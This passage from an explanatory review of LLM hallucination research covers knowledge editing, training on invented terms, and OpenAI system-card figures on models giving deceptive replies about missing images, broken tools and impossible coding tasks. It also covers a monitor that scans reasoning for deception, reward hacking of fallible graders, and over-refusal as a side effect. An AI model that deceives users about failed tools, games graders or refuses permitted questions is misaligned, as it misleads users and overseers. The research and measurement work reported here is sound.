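Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may be fundamentally unable to separate their right answers from their wrong ones perfectly. They think most progress on factual questions has come from models storing more facts, and much less from models recognising which facts they lack. Besides the AUROC values, they point out that classifiers trained to detect truth in a model's activity often fail on new kinds of statement, that models make some errors with high internal confidence, and that training models to confess deliberate violations did not teach them to confess hallucinations. They also plotted current models' scores on SimpleQA Verified, a corrected version of OpenAI's test. Most models rarely declined to answer and made many errors, those that often declined gave fewer right answers, and none gave many right answers with few errors.

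This is evidence of a gap in today's models, but it doesn't prove that the gap is permanent. A model's position on the plot also depends on how often its developer wanted it to decline to answer.

The conjecture is most convincing for false beliefs. If the training text repeats a popular misconception thousands of times, the model will probably store it in the same way as a true fact, and a signal based on familiarity or agreement will mark it as safe. The conjecture is less convincing for missing facts, because the model probably handles a birthday that never appeared in its training text differently from one that appeared in hundreds of documents, and better methods might detect that difference more accurately.

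The room for improvement therefore depends on how many errors are false beliefs and how many are guesses. In Kim and colleagues' data, only 4% of wrong answers were still confabulations once the models were allowed to say they didn't know. This might suggest that fixed false beliefs are rare, but Kim and colleagues classified only the wrong answers. If right answers change just as much when the wording changes, this instability is a poor guide to which answers are wrong.

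#### Will the signals improve?

Larger models might have better signals, and the H-neuron results give some support for this. On TriviaQA, the classifier was more accurate for the larger model in all three families. For Gemma, accuracy rose from 76.9% to 83.6%. On web questions, the classifier was more accurate for the larger model only in the Llama family, and slightly less accurate in the other two. The models also did not all get the same questions wrong, so each classifier had a different set of errors to detect.

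Another objection is that the information already exists inside models and researchers haven't yet learned to extract it. Yona and colleagues agree that trying to extract it is worthwhile and could reduce the number of correct answers models withhold by abstaining. But they doubt that a single internal representation of truth covers all the rare facts people ask about, because the methods tried so far have generalised poorly.

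The AUROC of 0.97 that Cavus and colleagues obtained on biomedical questions doesn't yet show that a general signal of that quality exists, though it appears to contradict the claim that no method comes near 0.95. They labelled only questions that the model got right in all ten attempts or in none, which leaves out those it answered most inconsistently. The AUROC also dropped to 0.63 on quiz questions.

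Training could also make a model's expressions of confidence more or less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-4 became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, and Yona and colleagues say this is a common effect of post-training. If so, developers could gain something just by preserving the calibration that pretraining produced. Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence better than other models even while hallucinating more, so a model can get better at expressing uncertainty without becoming more accurate. Scores for newer models, such as Gemini 4, will test the conjecture more directly than arguments about older ones.

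### Hedging instead of declining

If a model's right answers cannot be perfectly separated from its wrong ones, a model that must either answer without qualification or decline will always make errors or withhold right answers. Yona and colleagues propose that it instead answer and express its uncertainty. They call this "faithful uncertainty", and it requires the uncertainty in the model's words to match its internal uncertainty.

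They measure internal confidence by asking the question repeatedly. The confidence in an answer is 1 minus the share of repeated answers that contradict it. They measure the wording by its decisiveness, meaning the probability that a reader would give to the claim after reading only how the model put it. The faithfulness of a response is

1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence

where the average runs over all the claims in the response. Suppose a model answers the question about Kalai's birthday ten times and says 3 July in six of them. Its confidence in 3 July is 0.6. If it states the date flatly, a reader might take it as 95% certain, and the gap of 0.35 gives a faithfulness of 0.65. If it writes "I think it was 3 July, but I'm not sure" and a reader takes this as 60% certain, the faithfulness is 1.

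The proposal's main advantage is that the measure does not depend on the real date. To be faithful, a model's wording only has to match its confidence, and that confidence is available inside the system even for the rarest fact. Current models still do this badly. On a version of the score that weights all confidence levels equally, the best models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7, where 0.5 means that wording is unrelated to confidence.

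If the simulated model with an AUROC of 0.71 hedged the 59 answers it would otherwise have withheld, users would see 41 plain answers, 5 of them wrong, and 59 hedged answers, 39 of them right. This would be useful to someone who can check a hedged answer, but much less useful to someone who has to act on it immediately.

The five plain errors remain, and they are the strongest objection to the proposal as a way of eliminating hallucination. If a model answers 3 July all ten times, its confidence is 1 and stating that date without hedging scores at least 0.95, even though Kalai's birthday is in autumn. Yona and colleagues accept that only more knowledge can fix such mistakes.

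Teaching a model to hedge faithfully is difficult. A fixed set of training examples goes out of date as the model learns, because some hedges may now be attached to facts it knows. The model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, instead of using its own confidence. Its hedges would then look right on most tests but be wrong for rare facts that it does know. Users may also dislike the hedges, since many prefer decisive answers. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can limit a hedge to the one date or line of code it is unsure about, and that they do not propose hedging in creative writing.

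A model that can search the web still needs a good signal of what it knows, because it has to judge when its stored knowledge is enough and what to do when a web page contradicts it. Yona and colleagues report that current search agents often search for things they already know, which wastes time but does little harm. Failing to search when necessary is worse, since a model that is confident of a wrong date may not look up the right one. A developer can make the model search every time, but this no longer relies on the model's own signal.

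## Does curing one failure cure others?

A developer who had to correct every wrong birthday separately would never finish, so the case for patching depends heavily on whether fixing one failure also fixes others. Researchers have tested this with repairs ranging from rewriting a single fact to teaching a model to admit its own misbehaviour.

### Rewriting one fact

Knowledge editing changes one fact stored in a model without retraining the whole model. Researchers write the fact as a subject, a relation and an object. *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that still names Ilya Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist. The edit keeps the subject (OpenAI) and the relation (chief scientist) but changes the object to Jakub Pachocki.

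Two methods by Meng and colleagues, ROME (2022) and MEMIT (2023), made this approach well known. They locate the layers where the model seems to store the fact and change the weights there. ROME treats part of a layer as a lookup table in the form of a matrix, W. The matrix turns a vector k, which represents the subject, into a vector v, which carries information about it. To replace v with a new vector v*, ROME adds a correction to the matrix. In its simplest form, the edited matrix is

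W + (v* − v)kᵀ/(k·k)

For the subject with vector k, the correction adds v* − v, so the output becomes v*. For another subject with vector j, it adds the same change multiplied by (k·j)/(k·k). If the two vectors are orthogonal, this factor is zero and the edit doesn't change the other subject's output. If the factor is 0.1, the other subject's output receives a tenth of the change. ROME uses a weighted version of the formula that changes the outputs for common inputs less, and MEMIT makes many edits together and spreads them over several layers.

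Small side effects can add up over many edits. Suppose a developer makes 100 edits, and each pushes the same unedited fact by a tenth of a full edit in a random direction. The total of random pushes grows with the square root of their number, so it would be about 0.1 × √100 = 1, as large as a deliberate edit. After 10,000 edits it would be ten times as large. Real models will differ from this simple calculation, but it shows why a method that is safe for one correction may not be safe for thousands.

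Correcting even a modest share of a model's errors would take thousands of edits. Huang and colleagues took 143,557 facts on 26 topics from the database Wikidata, removed those with more than one right answer, and turned the rest into questions. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and each model gave between 12,619 and 14,366 wrong answers.

#### Do the edits work?

Earlier tests of editing used questions that the model could often answer already. On three widely used test sets, Llama 2 7B answered between 37% and 61% of the questions correctly before editing, and at least 94% after editing with ROME or MEMIT.

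Huang and colleagues built a stricter test, HalluEditBench, from about 2,000 confirmed wrong answers per model, so accuracy before editing was zero. One fine-tuning method that had scored at or near 100% on the older tests corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. MEMIT's score fell by a similar amount. ROME generally did somewhat better than MEMIT, but the two best methods, GRACE and in-context editing, left the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps a separate store of corrections and uses it when an edited question comes up, while in-context editing states the new fact in the prompt.

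The benchmark also tests whether a correction carries over to other questions:

| Test | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same fact, asked differently | Rephrased, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Slight gains or losses, except with in-context editing |
| Implied fact | "Where was the chief scientist of OpenAI born?" | Mostly worse than before editing; marginal gains at best with in-context editing |
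| Unrelated fact about the same subject | "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?" | In-context editing and one fine-tuning method changed the fewest answers |
| Objection from the user | "Your answer to the original question is wrong." | In-context editing did poorly |

The most revealing test is whether an edited model also gets implied facts right. If it has been edited to name Pachocki as the chief scientist, its answer about the chief scientist's birthplace should change from Russia to Poland. Huang and colleagues asked questions that required up to six such inferences, and most edited models did worse on them than the unedited ones. The edit had changed the answer to one question without giving the model a fact it could reason from.

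Correcting a model's answer to one question can make it worse at answering rewordings of that question. GRACE corrected the answers to more of the original questions than almost any other editing method, but it lowered accuracy on every kind of reworded question. The unedited models had answered some of the rewordings correctly despite getting the original question wrong, so GRACE turned some correct answers into wrong ones. Kim and colleagues would call these errors semantic illusions.

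In-context editing is the only method that helped much with rewording, but it hardly counts as a repair. The developer must know which fact the model needs and supply it each time. Because the correction exists only in the prompt, a user can easily persuade the model to abandon it.

Correcting one fact in a model does not change its tendency to answer when it lacks the information. A model edited to give the correct name of one chief scientist will still make up the names of others.

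### Declining questions about invented things

Training a model on a whole kind of question targets that tendency directly. Methods such as R-Tuning need new examples for each model, because models have learned different things. *Inducing Epistemological Humility in Large Language Models* (Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel, 2026) avoids this by training models on made-up terms. No model can have learned about them beforehand, so the same examples suit every model.

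The researchers began with 909 invented terms from an earlier benchmark and searched for each one on Google, Bing and Brave, and in Dolma, a public collection of three trillion tokens of training text. This left 676 terms. A large model then wrote questions that pair an invented term, such as "Nano-Sync Fusion Technology", with a real one. A good answer explains the real term and admits that the other is unfamiliar. Without special training, fifteen models did badly on these questions, scoring from 0.32% (Gemma 3 1B) to 20.66% (Llama 3.1 405B).

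For the training set, three large models wrote good answers to 8,961 questions on 16 topics. The researchers trained some models on 68,856 ordinary examples and others on the same examples with about 13% replaced by these questions and answers. They used the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, each under 100 randomly chosen training settings. This gave 400 pairs of models, with the two in each pair differing only in their training data. The test questions covered technology and social media, two topics absent from the training set, and used none of its terms. Another model graded the answers, and it agreed with human graders 97.2% of the time in a check of 400 answers.

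The table shows the median difference within pairs, apparently in percentage points. FactScore measures the share of correct claims in a biography, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Starting model | Invented terms | FactScore | MMLU | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | +0.19 | +0.39 | −0.26 | −1.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | +1.15 | +0.86 | −0.26 | −0.58 |
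| Gemma 3 4B, base | +24.95 | +0.69 | −0.35 | −2.29 |
| Gemma 3 4B, chat | +25.91 | +0.61 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

Gemma learned to recognise invented terms that were not in its training examples, on topics those examples did not cover. Its biographies also improved, but only about a fortieth as much. Llama improved very little on either test, though both models' gains were statistically significant.

Biographies probably improved so little because the model usually recognises the person's name and lacks only some of the details, whereas the training questions contain names it doesn't recognise. Claude 3.5 Haiku had the same problem with details when it recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with someone else's paper.

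A habit learned from training on one failure sometimes carries over to others. Two matched models wrongly described the singer Liam Payne as an actor. The one trained on ordinary examples went on to invent an acting career for him, while the one trained on invented terms stopped writing. This example isn't typical, because it comes from the pair of models with the largest difference in score.

Length doesn't explain the whole gain in FactScore, although a model could also improve its score by writing less, which gives it fewer chances to be wrong. The chat version of Gemma wrote biographies that were 3.2% shorter, but the base version wrote ones that were 0.7% longer, and its score improved just as much.

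#### Over-refusal and other side effects

A model that learns to treat invented terms as doubtful may start to treat real ones the same way. On questions about real terms, explicit statements of ignorance rose by 0.10 points (base Llama) to 1.84 points (base Gemma), but replies that ignored the terms fell by 1.65 to 5.19 points. As a result, all four models gave slightly more substantive answers.

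This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The training set included good answers to questions about real terms, so the models had been trained on exactly this distinction. Over-refusal is a greater risk with facts that a model has only partly learned. Wei and colleagues' experiments included many such facts, and fixed "I don't know" labels reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 12 points.

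Safety scores, which measure how well a model avoids harmful replies, fell significantly for the two base models. Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel suggest that the examples taught the models to be as helpful as possible whenever they were certain. The examples included no refusals of harmful requests, so nothing in them taught the models to treat such requests differently. The researchers expect later safety training to restore the scores, but they didn't test this. General knowledge declined slightly in all four cases, and the decline was statistically significant in two.

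The researchers also tested whether a simple classifier could distinguish real from invented terms by reading the models' internal activity. It was more accurate after the models were trained than before, especially in later layers. The direction in this activity that marked uncertainty was almost perpendicular to those that marked knowledge and safety. They conclude that a model can learn to express uncertainty without unlearning anything.

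The second finding is weaker evidence than it appears, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Llama 3.1 8B's activity has 4,096 dimensions, so the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. The cosines that Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel report are about this size. The models' MMLU scores fell by only about a third of a point, which is better evidence that they kept their knowledge.

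Gemma may have gained more than Llama because of where the training changed each model. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. In Gemma, the changes were concentrated in the part that passes on the output of the attention mechanism. In Llama, they affected nearly every part, and the researchers think the humble behaviour had to compete with other skills for limited room. This explanation is a guess because the researchers tested only two model families, but the results show that the same training data can repair one model and barely affect another.

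#### Invented code

*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) applies a similar idea to code. The task is to fill a gap in a program, given the text before and after it. Other models wrote plausible but false completions, and judge models helped select the most useful ones. After training on 100,000 selected examples, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B gave the exact right completion 18.8 points more often on Delulu, a benchmark for code hallucination. It also improved on two general tests of filling gaps in code, so there was no sign that the training made it worse at its ordinary task.

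*Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* reports "positive transfer to every language and every hallucination type", but the training may have covered every type. The 18.8-point result comes from a training set selected from many examples, and the researchers varied the type of hallucination, among other things, in separate experiments. Improvement on every type would be impressive evidence of transfer if they had trained on one type and tested on the others.

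### Admitting that an image is missing

OpenAI has reported the best-known repairs of particular situations. Its earlier reasoning model, o3, often described images that the user had failed to attach and made up information when its tools stopped working. For GPT-5, OpenAI built training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the tasks came from three settings:

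- In coding tasks, the model lacked something essential, such as network access, or the job was too large.
- In tasks that needed a tool, such as web browsing, OpenAI disabled the tool or made it return error codes.
- In underspecified requests, OpenAI removed something important, such as the image in a question about an image.

The table compares o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking. The first three tests resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench contains questions that are underspecified, badly posed or impossible to answer. Both models answered the SimpleQA questions without web access.

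| Failure | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive reply about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Deceptive reply when the browsing tool is broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deceptive reply on an impossible coding task | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Failure to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |
| Wrong answer on SimpleQA | 46% | 40% | 13% |

The improvement is very large on tests that resemble the training and much smaller elsewhere. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking declined to answer about 5% of the questions, and o3 declined almost none. Since gpt-5-thinking still got 40% of the questions wrong, it would probably have declined far more often if the missing-image training had taught it a general habit of admitting ignorance.

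The two models differ in more than their training on impossible tasks, though. OpenAI also worked directly on factual errors, and reports that gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many as o3 in long answers, even without web access. That work could explain some or all of the small gain on SimpleQA. Other changes could also have hidden a larger benefit from the impossible tasks. A controlled experiment would train the same model with and without the impossible tasks, as Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel did with invented terms.

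The repair generalised well within the trained settings. OpenAI tested 11 kinds of obstacle to coding tasks, and gpt-5-thinking was less deceptive than o3 on 10 of them. OpenAI also used a program to check the models' written reasoning for deception in a large sample of ordinary conversations. It flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On OpenAI's own test data, 81% of the responses the program flagged were deceptive, and it found 84% of the deceptive ones.

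#### Two repairs that came apart

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports similar tests on two later models, GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking. This time the missing-image questions are split into two groups. Strict questions require a particular form of answer, such as "Only output an integer", while lenient questions let the model explain.

| Deception rate | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
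|---|---|---|
| Missing image, strict format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Missing image, lenient format | 34.1% | 54% |
| Broken browsing tool | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding task | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary conversations | 7.7% | 1.6% |

GPT-5.2 answered most questions about images it couldn't see. OpenAI found that this was partly because the model prioritized the user's format instructions, and a model allowed to output only an integer can't indicate that the image is missing. This conflict was new, because the format had made no difference to GPT-5.1. It can't fully explain these answers, though, since their rate rose by 20 points even when the format was lenient.

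The broken-tool rate, meanwhile, barely changed. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on both situations in the same way, and both seem to require the same skill, noticing that something is missing and telling the user. If one disposition controlled both behaviours, they should have worsened together. Only one did, which is some of the clearest evidence that hallucination consists of separate dispositions, as the case for patching assumes. But it also suggests that fixing one may not fix the others.

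The missing-image figures for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 aren't directly comparable. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported the share of responses classified as deceptive, but for the later models it describes the test as measuring whether the model attempts an answer. The 9% and 34% figures therefore don't show that the fix had already weakened in GPT-5.1.

The higher rate on coding tasks came partly from cases where the task didn't match the existing code and GPT-5.2 tried to write the whole program from scratch. OpenAI calls this "arguably benign" because the model made a real attempt and didn't falsely claim success.

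OpenAI measured a much lower rate of deception in ordinary conversations with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-5.1. This rate includes false claims about tools, invented facts and citations, and answers that are more confident than the model's reasoning. An overall rate like this can fall while one failure gets worse, if that failure is uncommon in everyday use.

#### Models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a check for deception before release. OpenAI takes real conversations with the previous model, removes identifying details, has the new model rewrite the last reply, and labels the new reply automatically. It uses the resulting rates of deception mainly to warn of any large deterioration. This method covers what people actually ask, whereas the missing-image test focuses on a situation in which models are known to fail.

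OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) used the same method and reported that GPT-5.5 misbehaved more often than GPT-5.4 in some categories and less often in others. Invented facts appeared to become more common, but OpenAI suspects that removing identifying details causes false alarms in this category and may affect the two models differently. Even with that doubt, the mixed results suggest that different kinds of deception don't rise and fall together.

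OpenAI found that GPT-5.4 asked for much less background information in health conversations than GPT-5.2 did, and lists this among GPT-5.4's main weaknesses when information may be missing. A detail missing from a patient's history resembles an image missing from a request, but a model that has learned to point out one may still overlook the other.

### Training a model to confess

The broadest repair would be to make a model report everything it had done wrong, since that would include hallucinations of every kind. In 2025, Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess. According to Yona and colleagues, the models learned to confess intentional safety violations, but this ability did not transfer to hallucinations.

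Yona and colleagues attribute the difference to the information available to the model. A model that deliberately breaks a rule has the rule in its instructions and the violation in its reasoning or actions, so it only has to report them. When it gives a wrong birthday, it may have no information indicating that the date is wrong. They argue that training cannot make a model report an error that it does not represent internally, so improving its behaviour would not be enough to cure hallucination.

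This explanation works well for errors that a model makes with complete confidence. If a model gives 3 July as Kalai's birthday every time, an honest confession would be that it did its best and believes the date is right. But the explanation goes too far if applied to all hallucinations. Yona and colleagues review confidence signals that separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.85. These signals are far from perfect, but they show that models represent many of their errors to some degree.

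Suppose the model with an AUROC of 0.71 in their simulation gave the 59 answers it would otherwise have withheld and flagged each as a possible error. It would flag 20 of its 25 errors (80%), but about two thirds of the flagged answers (39 of 59) would be correct.

A trainer who penalised mistaken confessions as heavily as missed ones would teach this model not to confess most of its errors. The model would then appear unable to confess hallucinations, even though it had some information about them. How a trainer scores confessions could therefore matter as much as what the model represents.

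The models may also have learned to look for the wrong thing. A model trained only on confessing deliberate violations may search its record for broken rules and find none when it has guessed. In that case, a developer should train it on guesses. Wei and colleagues did training of this sort with a three-way reward, which removed more than half of Llama 3.1 8B's wrong answers.

The two explanations predict different results. If models fail to confess because they lack practice, training on factual errors should greatly increase honest confessions without adding many false ones. If they lack information, training should increase both kinds of confession, and practice could improve the balance only as far as the models' confidence signals allow. Wei and colleagues' results fit neither prediction perfectly. The model was only about one point less accurate than the untrained version, but it still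 got a fifth of the questions wrong.

Training can also make other failures worse. Yona and colleagues cite studies in which models that reason at length hallucinated more often and abstained less appropriately. They think this is because the models' training rewards them for reasoning through to an answer, even when they have no good way to tell whether it is true.

### What the repairs that spread have in common

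Fixing one failure seems to help with others when it teaches the model to respond to a cue they share. A knowledge edit supplies an answer without teaching a cue, which would explain why it often fails even when the same question is reworded. Training on invented terms teaches the model to respond to unfamiliar names. This carries over to other unfamiliar names, at least in Gemma, but only slightly to biographies, where the name is usually familiar. Training with missing images and broken tools teaches the model to respond to missing input, but a factual question, such as one about Kalai's birthday, has no input missing.

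The model must also be free to act on the sign. GPT-5.2 did worst on prompts that left no room to say the image was missing. It may have had all the information it needed and still produced an integer because it had learned to prioritize the required format over reporting the missing image.

This account affects the earlier calculation of how many repairs a developer would need. If each repair made every other kind of failure 0.1% rarer, 1,000 repairs would remove 82% of failures. Fixing failures on invented terms may reduce errors in biographies by more than 0.1%. If half of a model's biographical claims were wrong, a gain of 0.6 percentage points in accuracy would make those errors 1.2% rarer.

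But the calculation multiplies the effects of the repairs, which makes sense only if each repair adds something new. A second training set of invented terms would teach the model to respond to the same sign. Once the model reliably declines to answer when a name is unfamiliar, more of this training can do little to improve the biographies it writes. The benefit from each sign is therefore limited, however many repairs use it.

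A few well-chosen repairs could therefore fix many of the failures on a developer's long list. The remaining errors would be those with no usable sign that the model is wrong, such as a wrong date it gives with full confidence every time. To correct these, the developer has to supply the missing fact through more training text, a search engine or an edit. An edit may correct that date, but it won't correct other wrong dates.

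## Does later training undo the repairs?

After a model has learned to say "I don't know", developers train it further on mathematics, programming and other tasks, often by reinforcement learning. This can teach the model to guess again. Whether it does depends heavily on how the developer scores abstentions.

### Why guessing pays

Some scoring rules give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under such a rule, a model whose best answer has a probability p of being right scores p on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining.

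A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The average score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80% sure earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 on average and should answer. One that is 70% sure would earn −0.2 and should abstain. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this target, but that would put the threshold at two thirds.)

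Some exams for people use such penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, but most benchmarks for language models don't. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can repair software. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that an admission of ignorance may score below a fair reply that contains hallucinations.

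Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks contribute to hallucinations indirectly, because developers want high scores and so build models that guess. The effect is more direct when a developer uses the same scoring as a reward in training. OpenAI acknowledges that reinforcement learning can teach a model to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader, even when the model's own reasoning indicates uncertainty, because successful attempts earn a high reward.

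The two small OpenAI models compared on SimpleQA show how much a ranking depends on the penalty. According to Kalai and colleagues, o4-mini gave 24 right answers and 75 wrong ones per 100 questions, and gpt-5-thinking-mini gave 22 and 26. Their scores would be:

| Cost of a wrong answer | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini | A model that always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 22 | 0 |
| 1 (t = 0.5) | −51 | −4 | 0 |
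| 3 (t = 0.75) | −201 | −56 | 0 |

A penalty of a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put gpt-5-thinking-mini ahead. But with a penalty of 1 or 3, both models score lower than a model that never answers. When gpt-5-thinking-mini did answer, it was right only 46% of the time, slightly below the 50% needed to break even with a penalty of 1. These scores apply the penalties after the fact, though, and a model that knew about them might have abstained more.

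### When o3 hallucinated more than o1

In April 2025 OpenAI released two new reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. Both hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, OpenAI's own test of publicly available facts about people. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) gives these results:

| | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |
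| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI's later figures for o3 and o4-mini on SimpleQA are slightly better, probably because it re-tests the latest version of each model.

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. That can't explain o3's hallucinations, because o3 gave more right answers than o1. OpenAI's explanation is that o3 makes more claims, which raises the number of both accurate and inaccurate claims, but it said the cause needed more research.

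The figures fit this explanation. If both PersonQA rates are shares of all questions, o1 left 37% unanswered and o3 only 8%. Per 100 questions, o3 gave 29 more answers than o1, of which 12 were right and 17 wrong. o3 therefore scores 12 points higher when wrong answers carry no penalty, but o1 scores higher, 31 to 26, when one point is deducted for each wrong answer.

None of this proves that reinforcement learning caused the increase. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning too, and the models may differ in many other ways. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) noted that, as far as he could tell, OpenAI had shared no further details of PersonQA. He doubted that the result deserved dozens of headlines.

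OpenAI's next reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking, did better than o3, though only slightly on SimpleQA. OpenAI also tested both models on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations, with browsing turned on. The share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower for gpt-5-thinking than for o3, and the share of replies containing a major error was 78% lower.

Since then, newer versions of OpenAI's models have not always been more accurate, though the changes are small. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on SimpleQA. Right answers fell from 46% to 44%, and wrong ones rose from 49% to 52%. According to the news site Aigazine, OpenAI found incorrect claims in about 1.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking.

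OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in conversations where users had flagged a mistake. OpenAI also gave both models tasks that would normally need a search tool, but made the tool unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra did. The repair for broken tools that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 has therefore either lasted or been renewed.

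### Training on problems that always have an answer

Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights on competition mathematics. A right answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or a refusal earned 0. They then gave the models unanswerable questions and told them to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

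The chat version of Qwen2.5 7B declined 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before this training and 8% afterwards. After training, none of the four models declined more than 16% of the questions in any of the three sets.

In one problem, someone erases a number from a list of consecutive whole numbers on a blackboard, and the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The original problem states that the numbers start at 1, so they must run from 1 to 69, and the erased number is 7. Shi and colleagues removed the starting point, which leaves more than one possible answer. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. That fits if the numbers run from 27 to 44, but the model presented it as the only answer.

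To repair the damage, the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, for which only a refusal earned a point. Another model, o3-mini, wrote these versions using methods such as deleting a key fact or making it vague. In a manual check, about 87% of them were satisfactory. The table compares models trained with and without these problems.

| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Right on MATH-500 | Right on AMC 2023 |
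|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 70% → 70% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, chat | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 72% → 72% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 43% → 40% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 70% → 70% | 57% → 47% |

The three larger models learned to decline unanswerable problems. Their accuracy fell only slightly on MATH-500 but more on the 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. The smallest model learned to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

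Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge, because training on mathematics also made them decline factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?". But all the answerable test questions were mathematical, so a model that refused every factual question would score 100% on the factual test. A score of 99% might therefore partly reflect excessive refusal.

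The reward also differs from a penalty for errors, because a wrong answer and a refusal still earn the same on solvable problems. Declining earns a reward only on unanswerable problems. Let u be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, and p the probability that the model would answer correctly if the problem were solvable. Answering earns (1 − u)p on average, and declining earns u.

If a model cannot tell solvable problems from unanswerable ones, u is the share of unanswerable problems in its training set. When that share is 10%, declining is the better choice if p is below one in nine, and at 50% it is better unless the model is certain. This may be why larger shares reduced accuracy. For the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% with no unanswerable problems in the training set to 45% when they made up half of it.

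### Teaching a model new facts

Training on worked examples can also encourage guessing. John Schulman had warned that training a model on answers outside its knowledge teaches it to guess. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) by training models on closed-book questions and varying the share of answers that were new to the models.

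In experiments by Gekhman and colleagues, models learned new facts much more slowly than facts that agreed with what they already knew. As the models learned the new facts, their tendency to hallucinate rose in proportion. Kalai and colleagues cite this work as showing that hallucination can fall at first and rise only later, which suggests that stopping training early would avoid some of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues say their results support the view that models acquire facts mostly in pretraining and learn to use them more efficiently in later training.

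*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a 2024 finding that models respond to unfamiliar questions by imitating the responses attached to unfamiliar examples in their training data. A model that had seen confident answers there would answer confidently, and one that had seen "I don't know" would presumably say that instead. This could explain both why training on new facts does harm and why Meta's refusal examples worked for Llama 3.

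The second finding, from 2025, was that when a model learned new answers, the names in them became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. For example, a model that had just learned that Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist might then give his name in answer to other questions. Researchers were still studying the causes and possible remedies in 2026, for instance in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*.

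The effect can be large. When Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on questions with their correct answers, its average rate of wrong answers across four test sets rose from 53% to 75%, and its average rate of right answers fell from 32% to 25%. The model stopped abstaining, which accounts for 15 points of the rise in wrong answers. The other 7 points came from a net loss of right answers.

When the model also had documents to consult, the same kind of training did much less harm. Wrong answers rose from 54% to 59%, but right answers also rose, from 38% to 41%. This fits Schulman's account, because a model that can find the answer in a document is not learning to make one up.

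### Rewards that penalise confident errors

Wei and colleagues' three-way reward, in which an error costs one point, corresponds to a target of 50%. When Llama 3.1 8B had documents to consult, this reward both increased its right answers and reduced its wrong ones:

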